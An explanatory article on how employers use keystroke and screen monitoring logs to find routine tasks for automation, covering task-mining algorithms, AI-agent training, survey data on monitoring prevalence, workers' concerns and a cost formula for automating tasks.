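# Using employee keystroke and activity monitoring to find tasks for automation, and the labour-relations problems this raises

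## What is activity monitoring, and how did it become a way to look for work to automate?

Activity monitoring is the automatic recording of what a worker does on a work device: keystrokes, clicks, open windows, periods without input, and often screenshots. Employers have long used these records to check whether staff are working. Some now use them to find repetitive tasks that software could take over. Workers object both to being monitored and to what employers may do with the records, including automating their work.

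*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines activity monitoring to include calls, emails and web use as well. It excludes door cards, cameras and GPS, which record where workers are and when they come and go. Commercial products typically track active hours, keystrokes per minute, idle time and application use, and take screenshots at random intervals, according to *Why every click you make at work*, an academic's analysis for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

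Some products keep only totals of this kind. Others keep an interaction log, a time-ordered list of clicks, keystrokes and other actions, which research papers call a UI log (for "user interaction"). Here is an invented stretch of one, for a clerk who is entering a supplier's invoice:

| Time | Program and window | Action | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Email, "Invoice 4471" | Click | Open attachment |
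| 09:14:09 | PDF reader, "INV-4471.pdf" | Copy | 1,280.00 |
| 09:14:15 | Spreadsheet, "Invoices March" | Paste | Cell D212 |
| 09:14:21 | Browser, "New supplier invoice" | Click | Field "Amount" |
| 09:14:23 | Browser, "New supplier invoice" | Type | 1280.00 |
| 09:14:31 | Browser, "New supplier invoice" | Click | Button "Submit" |
| 09:18:40 | None | Idle | 4 min 9 s |

Vu, Leopold and van der Aa (2025), in *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?*, a study of the automation market, note that such logs record the caption of a button or the label of an input field along with the action. These labels show that the sixth line is the submission of an invoice, not just a click somewhere on a screen.

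### Three uses of one record

An employer can use these lines to judge the clerk. It can combine a day's periods of input and inactivity, such as twenty-nine seconds of input followed by four minutes of none, into an activity score. This is the familiar use of monitoring, and it extends well beyond keystrokes. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the pharmacist Lannie Duong's employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long with each patient.

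The same lines can also point to a task worth automating. For that purpose, the useful information is that a clerk copies an amount from a PDF to a spreadsheet and then to a web form, and that the same steps occur forty times a day on six people's computers. The clerk's name hardly matters. A sequence of steps that workers repeat in much the same form is called a routine.

Activity records can also be used to train an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer and can adapt its steps. A developer pairs each picture of the screen with the action the person took next, and trains the model to produce that action when a similar screen comes up. Meta began recording its US employees' computer use for this purpose in 2026, saying that its models need real examples of how people use computers, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became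 training data*. The article links such projects to a shortage of data, since AI companies have already heavily mined the most accessible human-written text and want data of their own. Other companies look for work data elsewhere. RTÉ notes that OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors to upload real documents and spreadsheets from their past and current jobs.

Judging staff, finding tasks to automate and training an agent require different amounts of detail. Activity totals are enough for judging staff. Finding tasks requires the order of actions and the labels on the screen, because a count of keystrokes per minute doesn't show what the keystrokes were for. Training usually requires images of the screen too. An analyst can calculate totals from detailed records, so a firm that records enough to find tasks or train an agent also has the data to rank its staff by activity. A firm that starts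 with a supervision tool can use its records to find tasks or train an agent only if the tool keeps more than totals.

If a firm's monitoring records are detailed enough, little except rules and promises prevents it from reusing them. The firm has already paid for the recording, so analysing the data for a new purpose costs almost nothing. Many firms also collect data before they have a use for it. In Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University who reviewed the research on monitoring, describes companies with "terabytes of data on a drive somewhere" and no idea what to do with it.

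The data may also leave the firm. Researchers at Northeastern University examined nine monitoring platforms and found that all of them exposed workers to numerous third-party web domains. ABC News reported on a joint investigation by three American universities, which found that some of the most common programs had shared names and email addresses with hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. Under the "purpose limitation" rule in European data-protection law, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Workers in the United States have far fewer safeguards.

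### From the stopwatch to task mining

The idea of recording work to reorganise it is older than the computer. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor set out a method called time study. An observer finds ten or fifteen men who are especially skilful at a job, writes down the elementary movements each of them makes, and times every movement with a stopwatch. The observer then discards the slow and useless movements and joins the quickest that remain into a single sequence, which becomes the standard for everybody. Taylor said openly that managers were to gather the knowledge workmen had carried in their heads and turn it into rules.

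According to Platformer, once skilled labour was broken into measurable pieces, managers could speed up the pieces and assign them to cheaper workers. By 1913, Henry Ford had supervisors at his Highland Park plant timing workers to a tenth of a second. Workers who expected a fast time to become the new norm had good reason to slow down while being timed.

In offices, software took over the timing of work. Late twentieth-century tools measured basics such as hours worked and tasks completed, according to FM magazine's *How AI is changing the way companies watch workers*, and programs that capture keystrokes and screenshots became widespread in the 2000s. Managers bought them mainly to supervise employees.

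Office automation developed separately, from the records that business systems already keep. An order or invoice database records the time of each step, and specialists call the resulting list an event log. Process mining uses these logs to reconstruct how work flows through a firm. For example, an analyst compares the steps each invoice went through (received, entered, approved, paid) to find where invoices wait, return to an earlier step or skip a check. Vu and colleagues describe firms using the results to find bottlenecks and compliance problems, and to decide what to automate first.

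Robotic process automation, or RPA, gave those firms a cheap way to act on the findings. The "robot" is software that follows rules to repeat fixed sequences of clicks and entries on the same screens a person would use. Some bots wait for an employee to start them, while others run on a schedule or after a trigger. For example, a bot might archive an invoice once it is paid. Firms can use bots without changing their old systems. But because a bot follows a fixed sequence, it cannot handle a redesigned form or an exception, meaning a case that the usual steps do not cover and that someone must handle differently.

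Event logs do not record enough detail to build such a bot. In the clerk's case, the invoice system would hold one entry: user 207 created invoice 4471 at 09:14:31. It would have no record of the email, the PDF or the spreadsheet. Vu and colleagues give two examples of work that event logs miss, opening an email attachment and editing a spreadsheet. Task mining means finding repeated tasks in interaction logs or screen recordings, including work that business systems do not record.

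Process mining tracks an invoice as it passes from person to person, while task mining records what each person does to process it. With process mining, a manager might learn that invoices sit for two days before anyone enters them. Task mining in the same department might show that each entry takes half a minute and that the clerk enters one number twice, once in a spreadsheet management didn't know about. A firm that has only the event log from process mining may buy a bot for the wrong step.

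For a while, task mining was less widely available than process mining. Vu and colleagues analysed the websites of 18 leading automation vendors and found that 12 offered process mining and only 2 offered task mining. Ten sold recorders that turned an employee's deliberate demonstration of a task into a bot, so the industry was better at copying a task someone had already chosen than at finding one. The study cites nothing published after 2021, so its counts probably describe a market several years old.

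AI agents have changed which activity records are useful. An analyst looking for RPA candidates wants routines that run the same way every time and discards the rest of the log as noise. An agent can in principle cope with a form that has moved or a supplier who explains a discount in a paragraph, so these irregular cases become worth recording too, because the agent has to learn to handle them. Vu and colleagues already saw vendors adding machine learning to automate less structured and potentially even cognitive tasks. RTÉ's contributor argues that watching workers is more than a century old and only its purpose is new, in that Taylor used a stopwatch to produce instructions for other workers, while task mining produces them for software.

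### How common it is

Estimates run from one worker in five to nearly every firm. Much of the spread comes from who is counting, and what.

The best-documented figures come from the European Commission, which has no monitoring product to sell. For its AIM-WORK survey, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 70,316 people of working age by telephone in all 27 EU member states between October 2024 and January 2025. In the Joint Research Centre's results, 37% of EU workers report automatic monitoring of their hours, and 36% report using cards that log their entry, exit or movement. More intrusive forms are rarer. Cameras cover 14%, monitoring of internet use covers a similar share, and every other form is around or below 10%, which would include keystroke and screen logging. Monitoring of computer activity is most common in finance, public administration, IT, professional services and energy.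 Most of these are office sectors, where task mining has the most computer work to analyse.

American figures are higher. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024), published by the nonprofit research organisation Washington Center for Equitable Growth, uses a July 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers by the polling firm YouGov. In that survey, 68.5% reported at least one kind of electronic monitoring, including cameras and location tracking. Of the 83% who regularly use a phone, tablet or computer at work, 52.1% said their employer monitors that use at least some of the time, or roughly 43% of all workers. A Pew Research Center survey put the monitoring of work computers at 35%, according to Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US*.

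These figures all reflect what workers believe. Hertel-Fernandez points out that the software can run without workers' knowledge, and that other workers may believe they are monitored when they are not, so the true share could be higher or lower. The evidence is clearer for people who find their work through online platforms. *Algorithmic control*, by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, found that 53% of almost 4,000 such workers in 15 countries reported screenshots and keystroke logging.

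The most striking numbers come from weaker sources. ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, polled 1,500 employers and 1,500 employees for its *U.S. survey* and reported that over 73% of companies had online monitoring tools. Resume Builder, a job-seekers' website, reported 96% in 2023 for US firms with remote staff. At the low end, ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* reports that one worker in five has an activity tracker, a figure it took from a company called Software Finder.

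The gap exists partly because a firm that monitors a single team counts as a monitoring firm, so the share of companies that monitor tends to be well above the share of workers who are monitored. Marketing departments also gain from dramatic headlines, and private pollsters often do not explain their methods, as Hertel-Fernandez complains. None of these figures shows how many employers search monitoring records for tasks to automate.

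### What employers want from the record, and what workers fear

An employer who wants to automate has to know what staff actually do, and asking them is a poor way to find out. People describe a job as it is supposed to go, leaving out the steps they take without thinking and the workarounds they would rather not mention. Manuals go out of date when forms change. A log of ordinary working days records the workarounds and how often they happen. The firm can then compare the hours a task takes with the cost of automating it, a calculation that Vu and colleagues place at the start of an automation project. The tasks found this way are often tedious copying and pasting, and the stated purpose of robotic process automation (RPA) is to free people from such tasks for work that needs their knowledge. The employer also pays for the hours and owns the computers, and would say that a firm that automates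 on a manager's hunch is more likely to break something its staff depend on.

A log detailed enough to guide automation can also put the worker's job at risk. Tedious tasks fill paid hours, and if software takes over the forty invoices a day, the worker may lose the job. The worker did not choose to create the log, usually cannot read it, and has only the employer's word that it will not be used in an appraisal. In the ABC News story, Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says employers can now assemble "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. She adds that employers tend to try out the more intrusive kinds of data collection first on the people with the least power in the labour market.

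## How does software turn clicks and keystrokes into a list of tasks?

The invoice clerk's log covers half a minute of work on one invoice. A log of the clerk's whole day would run to thousands of lines, mixing invoices, emails, mistyped amounts and a look at the news, with nothing to mark where one task stops and another starts. Task-mining software produces a list of tasks in six steps. It records the actions, removes obvious slips, and normalises the rest so that two instances of the same action look alike. Then it cuts the log into separate performances of tasks (segmentation), groups similar performances into routines, and names each routine.

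Segmentation causes most of the trouble. In a business system's records, every entry carries a case number, so software can collect all the entries for invoice 4471 and put them in order. In *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation*, de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli (2025) point out that an interaction log has no such number and mixes several kinds of routine, whereas process mining expects a log of a single process. If a clerk pastes 1,280.00 into cell D212, nothing in the log entry connects the paste to invoice 4471.

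The obvious substitutes for a case number also fail. Website operators use network addresses or pauses to separate individual visits in a stream of clicks. Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs*, note that addresses cannot separate one worker's tasks from each other, and that pauses help only if the worker takes a break after every task. Methods that restore missing case numbers in business records need either a model of the process beforehand or a process in which no step repeats. An analyst with an interaction log has no such model, and steps in the log repeat all the time.

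### Recording, cleaning and normalising

Some programs don't let a recorder read the labels of their buttons and fields. Leno and colleagues limit themselves to spreadsheets and web browsers, where a recorder can read the name of the cell or form field. For other programs, a recorder can use the accessibility tree, a description of buttons and fields that an application supplies to screen readers and similar aids. *Work2Skill* (2026), a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions that turns recordings into instructions for AI agents, uses this tree. Some applications supply much fuller descriptions than others, and where an application supplies none, the recorder has only the screenshot.

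Cleaning removes actions that a later action overwrites. *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, includes a 49-line log of a clerk who copies two students' details from a spreadsheet into a university web form. For the second student, the clerk first copies the country of residence from the wrong row ("Germany"), then copies "Australia" from the right one, and only the later copy reaches the form. A rule that deletes the earlier of two successive copies removes the mistake. Such rules work for mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern, but they don't remove the steps of answering an email halfway through a record, because those are an ordinary sequence of actions.

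Even after cleaning, almost every line is unique, because names, dates and phone numbers differ from one record to the next. Leno and colleagues therefore divide the details of each action into context parameters, which describe where the action happened (the program, the page, the field), and data parameters, which hold what the worker typed or copied. Normalisation keeps only the context parameters, so typing "Albert Rauf" and typing "Audrey Backer" into the field "Full Name" count as the same action.

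Someone who knows the work has to decide what counts as context. In the invoice clerk's spreadsheet, the column is context, but the row changes with every invoice, so software that kept the row number would treat each paste as a new kind of action. Dropping the data gives only limited privacy protection, because the recorder has already saved the values and the software uses them later to work out whether a bot could fill in the form.

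### A ten-line log, worked by hand

The 2020 paper by Leno and colleagues explains the remaining steps with a shorter version of the student log:

| Line | Action and field (kept) | Value (dropped) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "New Record" | |
| 2 | Edit "Full Name" | Albert Rauf |
| 3 | Edit "Date" | 11-04-1986 |
| 4 | Edit "Phone" | +61 043 512 4834 |
| 5 | Click "Submit" | |
| 6 | Click "New Record" | |
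| 7 | Edit "Date" | 20-06-1987 |
| 8 | Edit "Phone" | +61 519 790 1066 |
| 9 | Edit "Full Name" | Audrey Backer |
| 10 | Click "Submit" | |

Without the values, the ten lines contain only five different actions. The software draws a graph with one point per action, and an arrow wherever one action directly followed another:

- New Record → Full Name, and New Record → Date
- Full Name → Date, and Full Name → Submit
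- Date → Phone (this happens twice)
- Phone → Submit, and Phone → Full Name
- Submit → New Record

The graph contains a loop, since following the arrows from any action can lead back to it. To find where the loop begins, the software looks for an action that every route from the start of the recording must pass through, which here is New Record. Only one arrow leads back to New Record, Submit → New Record, and it marks the point where one performance of the task ended and the next began. Leno and colleagues call this arrow a back-edge.

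The software deletes the back-edge and checks for further loops. It finds one, Full Name → Date → Phone → Full Name, which doesn't correspond to anything the clerk was repeating. This loop exists only because the clerk filled in the name first for one student and last for the other. A route can enter it at Full Name or at Date, so no single action begins it. In such cases the algorithm removes one arrow, here Phone → Full Name, and no loops remain.

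The software then reads the log from the top, opening a segment at each New Record and closing it at the next Submit, because the back-edge pairs those two actions. This gives two segments, lines 1 to 5 and lines 6 to 10. If the clerk had checked the news between lines 5 and 6, the software would have discarded those clicks as noise because they fall between segments.

The last step is to find what the segments have in common. Leno and colleagues look for actions that occur in the same order in different segments, allowing other actions in between. Both segments contain New Record, Date, Phone and Submit in that order. The pattern leaves out Full Name because its position differs between the two segments. A pattern's support is the share of segments that contain it. This four-step pattern has a support of 2/2, or 100%, while each of the two complete five-step sequences has 1/2, or 50%.

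The result therefore depends on the support threshold. Requiring 100% support produces a routine without the student's name, and a bot built on it would submit records without names. At the 10% threshold that Leno and colleagues used in their tests, both complete sequences qualify. Software that ranks patterns by "cohesion", a pattern's length minus the median number of gaps in it, gives each complete sequence a score of 5 and the four-step pattern, which has one gap, a score of 3. It therefore chooses the complete sequences and lists two routines where a person would see one.

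The 2021 version deals with this duplication by merging routines that have the same effect. It also uses the values that normalisation dropped to check whether a program could compute each form entry from the data the clerk could see. In the longer log, for instance, the clerk rewrites 11/04/1986 as 11-04-1986, and a simple rule can do the same. The output is a specification that an analyst can convert into an RPA bot.

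### From artificial logs to real employees

Leno and colleagues first tested the method on nine artificial logs from an earlier study, which simulated routines of increasing complexity. The largest held 2,000 performances and more than 28,000 actions. They deleted the markers between performances, and the software restored every one. These logs were easy, however, because they contained no stray actions and the routines in them always began with the same action.

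In a test closer to office work, one of the researchers copied student records into a web form fifty times and filled in reimbursement requests fifty times, following strict guidelines. The software found the right number of segments in both recordings. The contents of the segments differed slightly from the true ones, scoring 0.059 and 0.095 on a scale where 0 means identical. The software also found all 100 segments when the researchers joined the two recordings end to end.

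Then they interleaved the recordings, as if one person were working on both tasks at once. The software found 50 segments instead of 100, each combining a student record with a reimbursement. When the two tasks alternate, the repeating loop in the graph runs through both, and nothing in it shows that they are separate.

When the software picked the most frequent patterns first, it tended to break routines into fragments, because a short fragment occurs in more segments than a whole routine. On one artificial log, the routines it returned averaged 1.67 actions. When it ranked patterns by cohesion on the same log, the routines averaged 7.5 actions and matched the true routines much more closely.

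The most informative test involved two University of Melbourne employees who processed scholarship applications and recorded themselves without instructions on how to work. The software found five routine variants in one employee's recording of 693 actions. In one, the employee entered an application in the student system, assessed it and notified the student. In another, the employee lodged a ticket because an application looked like a duplicate. The other three were altered versions of these two. Leno and colleagues showed the results to the employee, who confirmed they were correct.

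The software found no correct routine in the other employee's recording. This employee did the same job but kept several worksheets open and switched between them just to look things up. Each switch added arrows to the graph, and the arrows created loops even though the employee wasn't repeating a task. A firm that ran the software on both recordings could easily conclude that only one employee did automatable work, when the difference was in how they used their windows.

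### Grouping by content instead of order

de Leoni and colleagues take a simpler approach to segmentation and put their effort into grouping. The user tells the software which actions complete a task, such as pressing a certain button, saving a file or sending an email. The software cuts the log after every such action. It then turns each piece into a row of counts, one count for each possible action. In the student log, with the actions in the order New Record, Full Name, Date, Phone and Submit, both segments become (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The different order of the fields, which split the routine in two under the older method, disappears.

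A standard clustering algorithm then groups pieces with similar counts, and each group becomes the log of one routine. Process-mining tools can use these logs because every performance has a number and every log covers one kind of work. They also recover the usual order of the steps, which the counts left out.

To imitate human inconsistency, the researchers added noise to the same nine artificial logs. A noise level of 0.4 deletes about one action in four and inserts about as many random ones. They ran ten tests on each log at each noise level. Their method identified the actions in each routine more accurately than three older methods at every level up to 0.4. It also usually did better on the order of steps, although its lead shrank as the noise increased.

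The older methods also often reported empty routines, meaning ones to which no part of the log was assigned. On the artificial logs without noise, 89% of the routines from an earlier method that Agostinelli had helped to design were empty, as were 70% of those from one variant of the method by Leno and colleagues. On a real company's log, that variant's figure was 85%, but two other variants of the same method produced no empty routines. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the older ones were meant to list the actions in a routine, not to sort performances, and de Leoni and colleagues had to adapt them.

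The company log also shows how much cleaning a real recording may need. It began with 13,001 performances. Before the test, the researchers removed types of routine that occurred fewer than a hundred times, along with performances in which the user had closed the window before finishing. That left 6,142 performances of eleven types, with names such as "create catalog" and "add goals". Unlike an ordinary keystroke recording, the log also had a special event marking the start and end of each performance.

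Without them, the method depends entirely on the user's list of completing actions. de Leoni and colleagues acknowledge that this takes knowledge of the work that a firm might not have. The list can also lead to cuts in the wrong places. If sending an email counts as completing a task, the software will cut the log at every email sent, even if a clerk is only asking a supplier about an unclear invoice and then goes on entering it. Because the method cuts the log into unbroken stretches, if a worker alternates between two tasks before finishing either, some pieces will still contain parts of both.

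### Letting an AI model read the record

All these methods treat actions as symbols. Software can count how often "Submit" follows "Phone" without information about what a phone number is, so an analyst still has to look at each routine and name it. Language models can use the wording of the labels, and models that process images can interpret the screen.

Verma and Counts, both at Microsoft, tested task naming on its own in *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026). They gave a language model the clicks and entries from 2,022 browser tasks on 137 websites. The model first described the actions in ordinary sentences, then inferred what the user had wanted to do. For one recording, it wrote that the user was creating a Walgreens shopping list and adding personal care and shower items. The actual task was to create a list and add four items from the personal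 care category.

Verma and Counts report an average similarity of 0.91 between the model's descriptions and the true ones. That number is hard to interpret, because any two short descriptions of shopping or travel tasks will be somewhat similar. Their search test is more informative. When they searched all 2,022 true descriptions for the closest match to each of the model's, the right one came first 86% of the time. But every recording in this test covered exactly one task, so somebody had already divided the activity into tasks.

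Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025) combined fixed rules with a language model in *Log2Plan*. They collected about 20 hours of desktop activity and split it into sessions wherever the user had been inactive for an hour. Rules then converted the raw events into 19 standard types, such as "Switch Focus" and "Text Input". OpenAI's GPT-4o divided the result into tasks and labelled each group of related tasks with the program or website, the type of action, a short title and a one-sentence description.

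They tested the labels indirectly, by letting an AI agent look up similar mined tasks before it attempted a new one. Across 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 28.0% of the time without the mined tasks and either 61.7% or 80.0% of the time with them. The paper's text and table differ on which of these two numbers is the success rate and which is the seconds per task. Either result is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the agent also learned from the mined tasks which buttons exist in Outlook and where to find them. That would help it even if a task had the wrong title.

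The best-documented tool of this kind comes from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with AI agents on 16 office tasks. The researchers hired 48 freelancers and recorded every mouse and keyboard action along with a screenshot. Recordings averaged 5,831 actions. Merging consecutive key presses and scrolls, and treating two clicks within a tenth of a second as a double click, reduced the average to 981.

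The tool cuts a recording wherever the picture changes sharply. It measures the change as the mean squared error between consecutive screenshots:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of pixel i in the two pictures and n is the number of pixels. Moving from a browser to a code editor produces a high value, but so does zooming in on a page, so this rule alone makes far too many cuts. A model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, therefore merges neighbouring pieces that belong together. It also writes a goal for each piece and summarises the goals into broader ones. For example, "adjust column width", "bold header row" and "add borders" become "apply formatting to data sheet".

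The paper describes merging as a judgement about whether two pieces share the same tools and goals, but the test in the instruction printed in its appendix is only whether both screens show the same software. By that test, two invoices that a clerk enters one after the other in the same browser would become one step. A single invoice that moves from email to spreadsheet to web form would stay in pieces, though the summarising step can put them back together, at least if the clerk does nothing else in between.

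Wang and colleagues had a model answer yes or no to whether each step's recorded actions fitted the stated goal, and whether the step was distinct from its neighbours. On the human recordings, 92.8% of steps passed the goal check and 83.8% passed the distinctness check. However, the same model had written the steps, and its instructions for the goal check were lenient. It was to answer yes if the actions merely attempted to move towards the goal, or if a step had no actions.

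To see whether these judgements could be trusted, the researchers compared them with human ones using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the share of cases in which the two agree and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappas were 0.637 for goals and 0.781 for distinctness, which researchers usually consider substantial. These results support using the model to judge these two questions, but they don't show whether the freelancers would have described their own work in the same words, which is closer to what Leno and colleagues asked the employee in Melbourne.

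*Offloading Score* (2026), a later study of how far people rely on AI, ran the tool with the newer GPT-5.1 and got a few steps with labels such as "No meaningful action visible".

### Untangling several tasks at once

Wang and colleagues gave each freelancer one task per recording. Employees rarely work on one task at a time, and two systems from 2026 address interleaved work.

*FOCAL* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each action to a task before any model processes a screenshot. A text-only model uses just the program name and window title to identify the task and select moments to examine more closely. A second model then describes the screenshots from those moments, with a separate memory for each task. Everything runs on the user's computer so that screenshots of emails or passwords never leave it.

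They tested this on 100 sessions in which a creative task, such as editing a video, stops for some YouTube browsing and then resumes. The system reached a task accuracy of 0.81. A simple alternative that described every screenshot and summarised them all together scored 0.03. That alternative was a weak comparison because it had no memory for separate tasks, and the sessions were short, averaging 16.5 actions. Still, the result shows that a capable model is not enough if the software feeds it everything in one stream.

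*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete successor to the 2025 tool, and two of the earlier tool's creators helped build it. A model compares the screenshots before and after each action and records what changed. It groups these changes into activities, such as submitting a request for a design change. Each activity then joins the existing task it most resembles or starts a new one. For every task, the software keeps a short summary and a list of identifiers, such as file names and web addresses, which keep the task's activities grouped when the worker moves between programs. A final pass merges tasks that have the same objective.

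The identifiers stand in for the missing case number. For the invoice clerk, "4471" appears in both the email's title and the PDF's name, so software that tracks it could connect the two.

Jiang and colleagues cut 38 recordings from the 2025 study into blocks and shuffled blocks from 2 to 15 different tasks into one stream. They scored the software with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of sorting the same items and equals 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The average score was 0.974. The software's estimates of the number of tasks in a stream were off by about half a task on average. These results are much better than the 50 segments out of 100 in the 2020 interleaving test, although the two tests differ.

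Real interruptions are probably harder for the software to separate. Every block in the shuffled streams held at least ten activities. In the original recordings, where people were supposed to be doing only one thing, 61% of sessions still contained switching between tasks, and a typical episode was just five steps long. Some errors also occurred because people visited personal websites during the recording and the software listed those visits as separate tasks. If an employer ran it on ordinary working days, the list would include the staff's private errands.

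The software is worse at describing how people did each task. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, rated its descriptions of the steps accurate 74.9% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the 2025 tool. Claude Sonnet 5 gave figures of 87.8% and 68.6%. Both judges scored the newer software higher, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. Two human annotators who scored the same 20 sessions also differed at times, giving the same answer 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48.

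The descriptions are also less accurate when people are correcting an error or searching for something. GPT-5.5 rated 66.7% of the descriptions in those stretches as accurate, compared with 79.9% in clean stretches. Error correction appeared in 89% of the sessions.

### From a list to a set of instructions

The newest tools also write a document of instructions for an AI agent to do the task, usually called a skill. In *Work2Skill*, a model goes through a recording, opens the images or video clips it needs, and writes down the steps, the rules for choosing between options and the checks that show the task is complete. It replaces details such as a particular name with a general description. Software then checks that the document has the right structure, but not that the instructions are correct.

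The researchers made 350 recordings, totalling about eight and a half hours, and tested four models with and without the resulting skills. The skills raised average scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points out of 100 on a set of personal office tasks, and by 3.11 to 7.50 on a broader set of computer tasks. In these main tests, each model repeated a task that a person had already demonstrated.

Jiang and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the agent has to handle new examples of the same kind of task. Skills from their software raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-5 mini, from 8.57% with no skill to 18.57%, so the agent still failed more than four times out of five. The best alternative way of learning from the same demonstrations gave a success rate of 14.29%.

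Most of these recordings are demonstrations, which avoid the hardest steps of the pipeline. The person chooses a task and records it from start to finish, so the software doesn't have to split the recording into tasks and has little to guess about the purpose. Two current products, OpenAI's Record & Replay and Anthropic's Record a skill, work this way.

A demonstration also lets the worker correct the result. In *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026), a system for specialist desktop software, a professional performs a procedure once while the software records it, then reviews the draft instructions and adds domain knowledge and settings missing from the recording. If the agent gets it wrong, they repeat the cycle. Mining records of a whole department's ordinary work can find tasks that nobody thought to demonstrate, but the resulting instructions don't get this review unless the employer goes back to the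 people who did the work.

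## How do firms decide which tasks are worth giving to an AI agent?

Task mining can leave a firm with a long list of routines and little idea which would be worth the cost of automating. Firms can start with the most frequent routines, but frequency alone doesn't show that a task can be automated. Leno and colleagues point out that a clerk may fill in the same web form repeatedly without the task being automatable. If the entries come from phone calls, for example, a bot has nothing to copy from. Their method checks whether software could work out each entry and screens out routines where it couldn't, unless a user can supply the missing values when setting up the bot.

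This yes-or-no test suits RPA, because a bot either has the value it needs or it doesn't. An AI agent can also read an email and work out the amount, but only some of the time, so the firm has to ask how often the agent will be right, how much it will cost to check its work, and what happens when a mistake gets through.

The working time at stake depends on how often people do the task and how long it takes each time. Variants, the different ways people do the same task, make an agent more expensive to build because someone has to decide which are correct and test the agent on each. Exceptions and unstructured inputs, such as free-text emails, lower the agent's success rate. If mistakes are expensive, the firm will want people to check more of the agent's work, which reduces the time saved.

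### Putting a price on a task

A simple formula turns these properties into an estimate of what automating a task is worth in its first year:

V = N[tw − rw − (1 − p)tw − c − eL] − B

The part in square brackets is the gain from one run. It starts with the cost of the clerk's time (tw) and subtracts the cost of checking the agent's work, of redoing the runs that fail, of running the agent, and of the errors nobody catches. Here are the symbols, with invented values for a department of 40 clerks who each enter 30 invoices a day, 220 days a year:

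| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where the firm can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Runs per year | 264,000 | Interaction log |
| t | A clerk's time per run | 4 minutes | Interaction log |
| w | Cost of an hour of a clerk's time | $40 | Payroll |
| r | Time spent checking each run | 0.5 minutes | Trial of the agent |
| p | Share of runs that nobody has to redo | 0.85 | Trial of the agent |
| c | Cost of running the agent once | $0.20 | Supplier's prices |
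| e | Share of runs with an undetected error | 1% | Audit of finished work |
| L | Average loss from such an error | $25 | Refunds, penalties, complaints |
| B | Cost of building the agent | $150,000 | Estimate |

A clerk's time for one run costs $2.67. After subtracting $0.33 for checking, $0.40 for redoing failed runs, $0.20 for running the agent and $0.25 for undetected errors, the firm saves about $1.48 per run. Over 264,000 runs the gain is $391,600, or about $241,600 after the build cost. In later years the firm doesn't pay to build the agent again, but it will have to maintain it, a cost the formula leaves out.

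If the agent succeeds only half the time and each run takes two minutes to check, the firm loses $0.45 per run, or $118,800 a year, even if building the agent costs nothing. The interaction log would be the same in both cases, because it records clerks doing the task before the agent exists.

With half a minute of checking, the agent has to succeed on about 29% of runs to cover its running costs and about 51% to repay the build cost within a year. Some agents would not reach even 29%. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a small model with instructions mined from recordings succeeded on fewer than one in five new tasks, though a larger model would probably do better.

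By the same formula, the task that takes each worker the most time may not be the best candidate. Suppose three specialists each do a twenty-minute task ten times a day, and checking takes two minutes. With the other values unchanged, the firm gains $9.55 per run, over six times as much as on an invoice. But there are only 6,600 runs a year, so the firm loses about $87,000 in the first year. If the agent cost $20,000 to build instead, the firm would gain about $43,000. Lower building costs therefore make many small tasks worth automating, including some that no RPA team would have considered.

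### What the log can't measure

An interaction log supplies only N and t, and their accuracy depends on how well the software divides the log into tasks. Multiplying them gives 17,600 hours a year for the invoice clerks, or $704,000 in wages. That is nearly three times the first-year value of $241,600, and the difference is entirely due to factors the log doesn't record.

A firm can estimate p by testing an agent on past cases. In 8VC's *Worktrace*, a venture capital firm's interview with the founders of a company it backs, co-founder Deepak Vasisht says that recordings of the same task done several times, by one person or many, provide examples for evaluating agents. This works only if the recordings keep enough detail to recreate each case. Removing names, amounts and customer details protects privacy but can also remove information the agent needs to repeat the work. The clerk's recorded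 result may also be wrong, so matching it doesn't guarantee success.

Undetected errors are harder to count because a supervisor would have to recheck a random sample of finished work, and rare errors need large samples. If a check of 300 invoices finds three mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. In the example, the first-year value would then be between about $116,000 and $294,000. The loss per error matters as much. If the average mistake costs $100 instead of $25, the value falls to $43,600, and above about $117 the project loses money in its first year.

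Clerks make mistakes too, so a fair comparison counts only the agent's extra errors. If clerks let through one wrong invoice in 200, the agent's 1% error rate is half a percentage point worse, and the first-year value rises by $33,000.

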